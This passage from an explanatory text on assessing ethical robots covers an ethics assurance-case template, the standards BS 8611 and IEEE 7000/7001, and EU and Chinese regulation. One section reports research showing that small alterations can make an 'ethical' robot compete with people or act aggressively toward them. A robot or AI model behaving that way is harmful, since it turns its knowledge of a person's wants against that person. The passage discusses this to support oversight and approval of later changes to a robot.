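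- **Justice:** the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are fairly distributed.
- **Transparency:** people can get the information they need to judge the other four.

The argument about justice directly supports the top claim, and the arguments about benefit, harm and autonomy support the argument about justice. For every benefit and hazard, the team has to establish what kind it is, how likely it is and how much it matters to the group concerned, and then keep monitoring it. The evidence might include crash tests, air-quality measurements and consultations with passengers. Where people cannot practically give consent, as with pedestrians, Porter and colleagues think a trustworthy regulator may give it for them.

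Their example is an imaginary robo-taxi service that runs from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile area. The team draws up three tables, for benefits, risks and limits on autonomy. The version below combines some of the entries.

| Group | Possible gain | Possible loss | What could make it acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and cheaper travel | Injury, loss of privacy, unwelcome fellow passengers at night | Guarantees about their data and a say in what the taxi takes into account |
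| Pedestrians | Slightly safer streets | Injury, filming, poorer detection of some groups of people | Changes to the streets for those most at risk, and compensation if they gain very little |
| Taxi drivers | None | Loss of work | Retraining or other jobs |
| Residents | Cleaner air | Pressure to change daily habits, and longer trips to affordable transport for people on low incomes | Public air-quality data, and a review of the service if quality falls below an agreed level |

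A conventional cost-benefit analysis could approve the service because thousands of small gains for passengers add up to more than the drivers' losses. The template does not allow this. No group may bear only risk, anyone who bears risk for a minimal benefit must be compensated, and nobody at risk may have their autonomy unduly restricted. If the team cannot meet these requirements by changing the system, its use or its surroundings, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that nobody should deploy the system.

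The team then checks whether the service would entrench inequality, for example because wheelchair users cannot board. In the last step, specialists and representatives of every group compare their intuitions about the tables with ethical principles and with legal, technical and financial facts. They propose adjustments until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. Porter and colleagues recommend including an independent person, such as an ethicist, so that the richest participants do not dominate.

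This procedure addresses an omission by the designers of most of the robots described so far, who considered only the user and perhaps one other person. But it assumes that the participants are willing to agree, which may not be true in real negotiations. If the taxi company says that retraining drivers would make the service unprofitable, the participants still have to judge whose objection is reasonable, and the definition doesn't include a way to do this. Porter and colleagues had not yet applied the template to a real system. They say its main practical limitation is that many of its entries have no defined measure. They also ask how far the list of affected people should extend, and whether it should perhaps include the miners who extract the minerals or future generations.

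For a care robot, the template would show where the evidence from earlier sections fits. A formal proof that the robot obeys its rule about refusals could support the claim about autonomy, but only alongside evidence that users endorsed the rule and that the robot can hear them say no. A regulator reading the argument could see any gap in this evidence and challenge it.

### Standards that prescribe a procedure

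Three published standards set out procedures for parts of this work. BS 8611, which the British Standards Institution published in 2016 and revised in 2023, extends hazard analysis to ethics. An ethical hazard is a possible source of ethical harm, which includes harm to psychological, social and environmental well-being. The 2016 edition listed 20 such hazards, including deception, loss of privacy, addiction and loss of employment.

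The assessor identifies a hazard, estimates the risk, chooses a way to reduce it and decides how to check that the measure worked. One hazard with a care robot is that a lonely user comes to believe it loves her. Designers could remove its expressions of affection, and researchers could interview users after a month to find out what they believe. BS 8611 also offers the benchmark that a robot should pose no greater ethical risk than a person doing the same job. A camera that never switches off records far more of someone's private life than a neighbour sees by looking in twice a day, so a robot with such a camera would need strong limits on what it stores and who can view the recordings. The standard is guidance, so it has no pass mark.

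IEEE 7000, published in 2021, starts earlier, when a product is still an idea. It describes five connected processes:

1. The team studies how people would use the system and whom it would affect.
2. It asks these people, with the help of several ethical theories, which values are at stake, and ranks the values.
3. It turns the most important values into requirements that engineers can build and check.
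4. It designs the system to reduce the risk of breaking those requirements.
5. Throughout, it keeps records that let the people concerned see how it handled their values.

Questions about consequences, duties and character can each bring out different concerns. When asked about consequences, a family may mention faster help after a fall. When asked about duties, they may mention their promise never to put their mother under surveillance. When asked about character, they may worry that they will visit less often. If privacy ranks high, the team might set a requirement that a tester can check, such as that nobody can recognise an undressed person from the robot's data, and then choose a low-resolution depth sensor over a camera. Conformity with IEEE 7000 shows that an organisation followed the standard's process, but an organisation can follow it diligently and still rank the values badly.

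IEEE 7001 covers only transparency. It sets a separate scale for each of the five groups introduced at the start, running from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the highest level). Designers can use the scales to set a target, and assessors can use them to score a finished robot. The table scores an invented care robot on the scale for users.

| Level | What users get | The care robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information about how the robot works, with example situations | Yes, a large-print guide |
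| 2 | Interactive training in which they can rehearse | Yes, a tablet app with a simulated fall |
| 3 | An immediate answer to "why did you just do that?" | Yes |
| 4 | An immediate answer to "what would you do if…?" | No |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the situation | No |

The robot scores 3 for users. If it also had a clear label about its camera, but its recorder stored only movements and the manufacturer kept the source code secret, it would score reasonably well for the public but poorly for investigators and certifiers. A good score for one group cannot make up for a bad score for another, because each group needs the information for a different purpose.

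A robot can score highly on IEEE 7001 and still behave badly. One that always overrode its user's refusal could reach level 5 by explaining this behaviour fully and in advance. BS 8611 helps a team find harms, IEEE 7000 helps it choose requirements, and IEEE 7001 measures what outsiders can find out about a robot, but none of these standards specifies what a robot should do after a fall.

### When someone changes an approved robot

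In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield raised a problem for approving any ethical robot. Their three experiments showed that small changes could make such a robot compete with people or behave aggressively towards them. To protect someone, a robot has to work out what that person wants and what would hurt them, and anyone who wants to exploit or harm the person can use the same abilities. A dishonest manufacturer, an intruder or an owner could alter the robot in this way.

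They still advocate ethical robots, but they conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse and that developing ethical robots without laws to govern the work would increase the danger. People can also misuse a robot with no ethical layer, since a strong arm is dangerous under any software. The problem remains for an inspector, however, who may have approved the robot precisely because of its ethical layer.

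Approval therefore has to cover changes made after the robot leaves the factory. It should name the exact software version and settings, because a proof like the one for the 2019 layer does not cover the thresholds. Manufacturers can make the robot reject unauthorised software and record every change, and regulators can require a new assessment after any significant change. Changes that users are supposed to make are harder to handle. If a daughter may tell the robot to share more of her mother's data, the assessment should cover the whole range of settings open to her and who may use them.

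### Whether to build such robots at all

A more basic objection is that robots should not make ethical decisions at all. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued this in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). They found none of researchers' common reasons for building moral machines convincing, including claims that such machines are inevitable, prevent harm, win public trust or would reason better than people. They argued that preventing harm requires engineers to make machines safe, and that describing safety as morality only confuses matters. A machine may also work in a morally charged place, such as a hospital, without anyone giving it a moral role. They proposed a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

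Machine ethicists, including Michael Anderson, Susan Anderson and Alan Winfield, published a joint response in the same year. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a moral agent. The robots in this field are explicit ethical agents in Moor's sense, which does not imply that they understand morality or deserve blame.

The fall example also shows that omitting the ethical layer doesn't always remove the ethical decision. A robot without a rule about refusals will still either call or not call, and its engineers will have made that choice without writing it down. With an explicit rule, an inspector can at least find the choice.

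Van Wynsberghe and Robbins have a stronger case where a person could decide instead of the robot. The robot might connect every fallen user to a monitoring centre, whose staff would listen to her and judge whether she meant her refusal. This would cost more, fail whenever the connection failed and let a stranger into her home against her wishes, but the decision would be made by someone who can be held responsible. An ethics assurance case should compare the robot with this kind of alternative before defending any particular rule, because showing that a robot decides well is of little use if it had no need to decide.

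### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, allow human oversight, and come with information that lets the organisations using them interpret their output. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as biometrics and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

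Other transparency duties apply sooner. Since August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. According to the law firm VdA, the duty to mark AI-generated content has been postponed to 2 December 2026. Neither duty requires providers to disclose how a robot chooses between actions.

Most robots count as machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, under the amending law, manufacturers of machinery will not, in principle, need separate assessments under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Instead, the European Commission must write the requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The new rules must reflect requirements that include risk management, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious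 incidents, according to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026). A robot that is a medical device stays under the AI Act, but the text published by the Council of the EU lets the Commission limit duties under the Act where product law already imposes equivalent ones.

The Machinery Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027, as Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* stresses. It already sets two requirements about decisions for machines that can change their own behaviour and work with some autonomy. Their control systems must record data about safety-related decisions, which manufacturers must keep available for a year. Where relevant, the machine must also give its operators an understandable explanation of what it is going to do and why.

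Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the removal of machinery from the AI Act's direct scope. It argues that AI now performs safety functions once left to mechanical guards or people, and that investigators must be able to trace its failures. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation's requirement to log safety decisions partly addresses this concern. But the regulation does not require a record of decisions unrelated to safety, which may include a robot's decision to film its user in the bathroom.

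The Machinery Regulation's rules on modifications have the same limit. A business that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, but a modification counts as substantial only if it affects safety by creating a hazard or increasing a risk. A change that made a care robot more deceptive without making it more dangerous would probably not count.

### China's guidelines and planned standard

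China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots on 30 November 2026. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that robots must be clearly marked as robots, and that people must be able to suspend, adjust or end their operation. The guidelines are not binding law. 谷's *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力* (2026) describes them as a reference for research institutions and researchers.

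Several provisions go beyond labels and stop buttons. According to 温 (2026), in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*, developers of highly autonomous robots should define which decisions the robot may make alone and when a person must confirm a decision. Developers of companion robots may not optimise for longer use or stronger emotional attachment. An inspector could check this by examining what the developers rewarded in training, which is easier than judging from a robot's conversation whether it is trying to keep its user attached.

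Under the guidelines, developers should also repeat the risk assessment after a major technical update, an added function, an increase in autonomy or a change of setting (刘, 2026, *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*). Unlike the EU's definition of a substantial modification, this list does not depend on a new safety hazard, so moving a robot from a factory to a nursery would be enough reason to repeat the assessment.

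A mandatory standard may follow for humanoid robots. In August, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed creating at least 100 humanoid robot standards by 2028, some on ethics and social impact, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December it opened a consultation on nine mandatory standards, including one on ethical design. Another would cover data recording, and the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard, according to Stan's *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (2026).

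MIIT's notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), describes the nine standards as projects applying for approval, with comments open from 3 to 9 December. The consultation is therefore on the plan to write the standards, and the requirements could still change. According to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), the plan would require a robot to keep reminding people that it is a robot, have a single control to switch off its emotional mode, ask users to confirm intimate physical contact, carry an identification code that nobody can alter, and protect data in private settings. The robot also must not encourage emotional dependence.

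Only some of these European and Chinese duties concern how a robot makes decisions. Others concern features an inspector can check without examining its decisions.

| Duty | Status on 5 December 2026 | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: event logs and human oversight for high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Decision-making |
| AI Act: telling people that they are dealing with AI | Applies now | Design feature |
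| Machinery Regulation: records of safety-related decisions, and telling operators what the machine will do and why | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Decision-making |
| Chinese guidelines: limits on autonomous decisions, points for human confirmation, no optimising for attachment | Published for reference | Decision-making |
| Chinese guidelines: visible identification as a robot | Published for reference | Design feature |
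| Planned Chinese standard: confirmation before intimate contact, no encouragement of dependence | Project awaiting approval | Decision-making |
| Planned Chinese standard: emotional-mode switch, identification code, encryption and deletion of data | Project awaiting approval | Design feature |

Most of the duties on decision-making require a record, an explanation or a human who can step in. The planned rules on intimate contact and dependence come closest to specifying how a robot should treat someone. A manufacturer could comply with everything in the table whether its care robot calls an ambulance despite the user's refusal or never does so.
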